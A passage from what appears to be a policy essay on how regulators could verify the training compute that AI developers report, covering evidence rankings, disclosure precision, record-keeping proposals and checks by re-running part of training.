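The same study ranks a developer's own running count of operations as the best evidence. If there isn't one, it ranks the data saved with a copy of the model above configuration files, released code and descriptions in papers. Saved data is probably more reliable because it can record the steps that the software completed, whereas a configuration file may give only the planned steps. But the 288-chip job shows that even a running count needs checking, since the software can use the wrong formula.

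Disclosure standards often call for less detail. The criteria in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, call for compute, chip hours and the number of chips to one significant figure, and a description of how the developer measured compute. At that precision, a reported total of 10^25 FLOP could mean anything from 0.95 to 1.5 × 10^25. This is enough to compare models of very different sizes, but not to determine whether a model has crossed the EU threshold.

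Erben and colleagues want developers to keep documents for regulators, including the cluster's specifications, the training time, utilisation and the estimation method. Elsewhere they ask for sequence lengths and token counts, and ideally a formula for each stage of training. Their list doesn't mention padding or epochs, so a regulator that adopted it should add both. They note that the AI Office can already request information from developers under Article 91 of the AI Act.

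These additions would take little work. Developers could provide totals for each stage. Erben and colleagues similarly suggest accepting combined figures instead of logs from every chip, because some hardware fails about every half hour in a cluster of 100,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists counting chip hours and counting declared operations among the tasks that don't appear to need significant research. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish templates for compute reports, along with acceptable error margins. These templates could include the records in the table.

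A dishonest developer could still falsify the records. To check them, a regulator could ask the developer to repeat a small part of the training, a method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes for confirming what chips were doing. The regulator could then see how much padding the repeated batches contained and whether the software had recomputed activations. To learn how often the model saw each text, the regulator would still need the data logs for the whole run.
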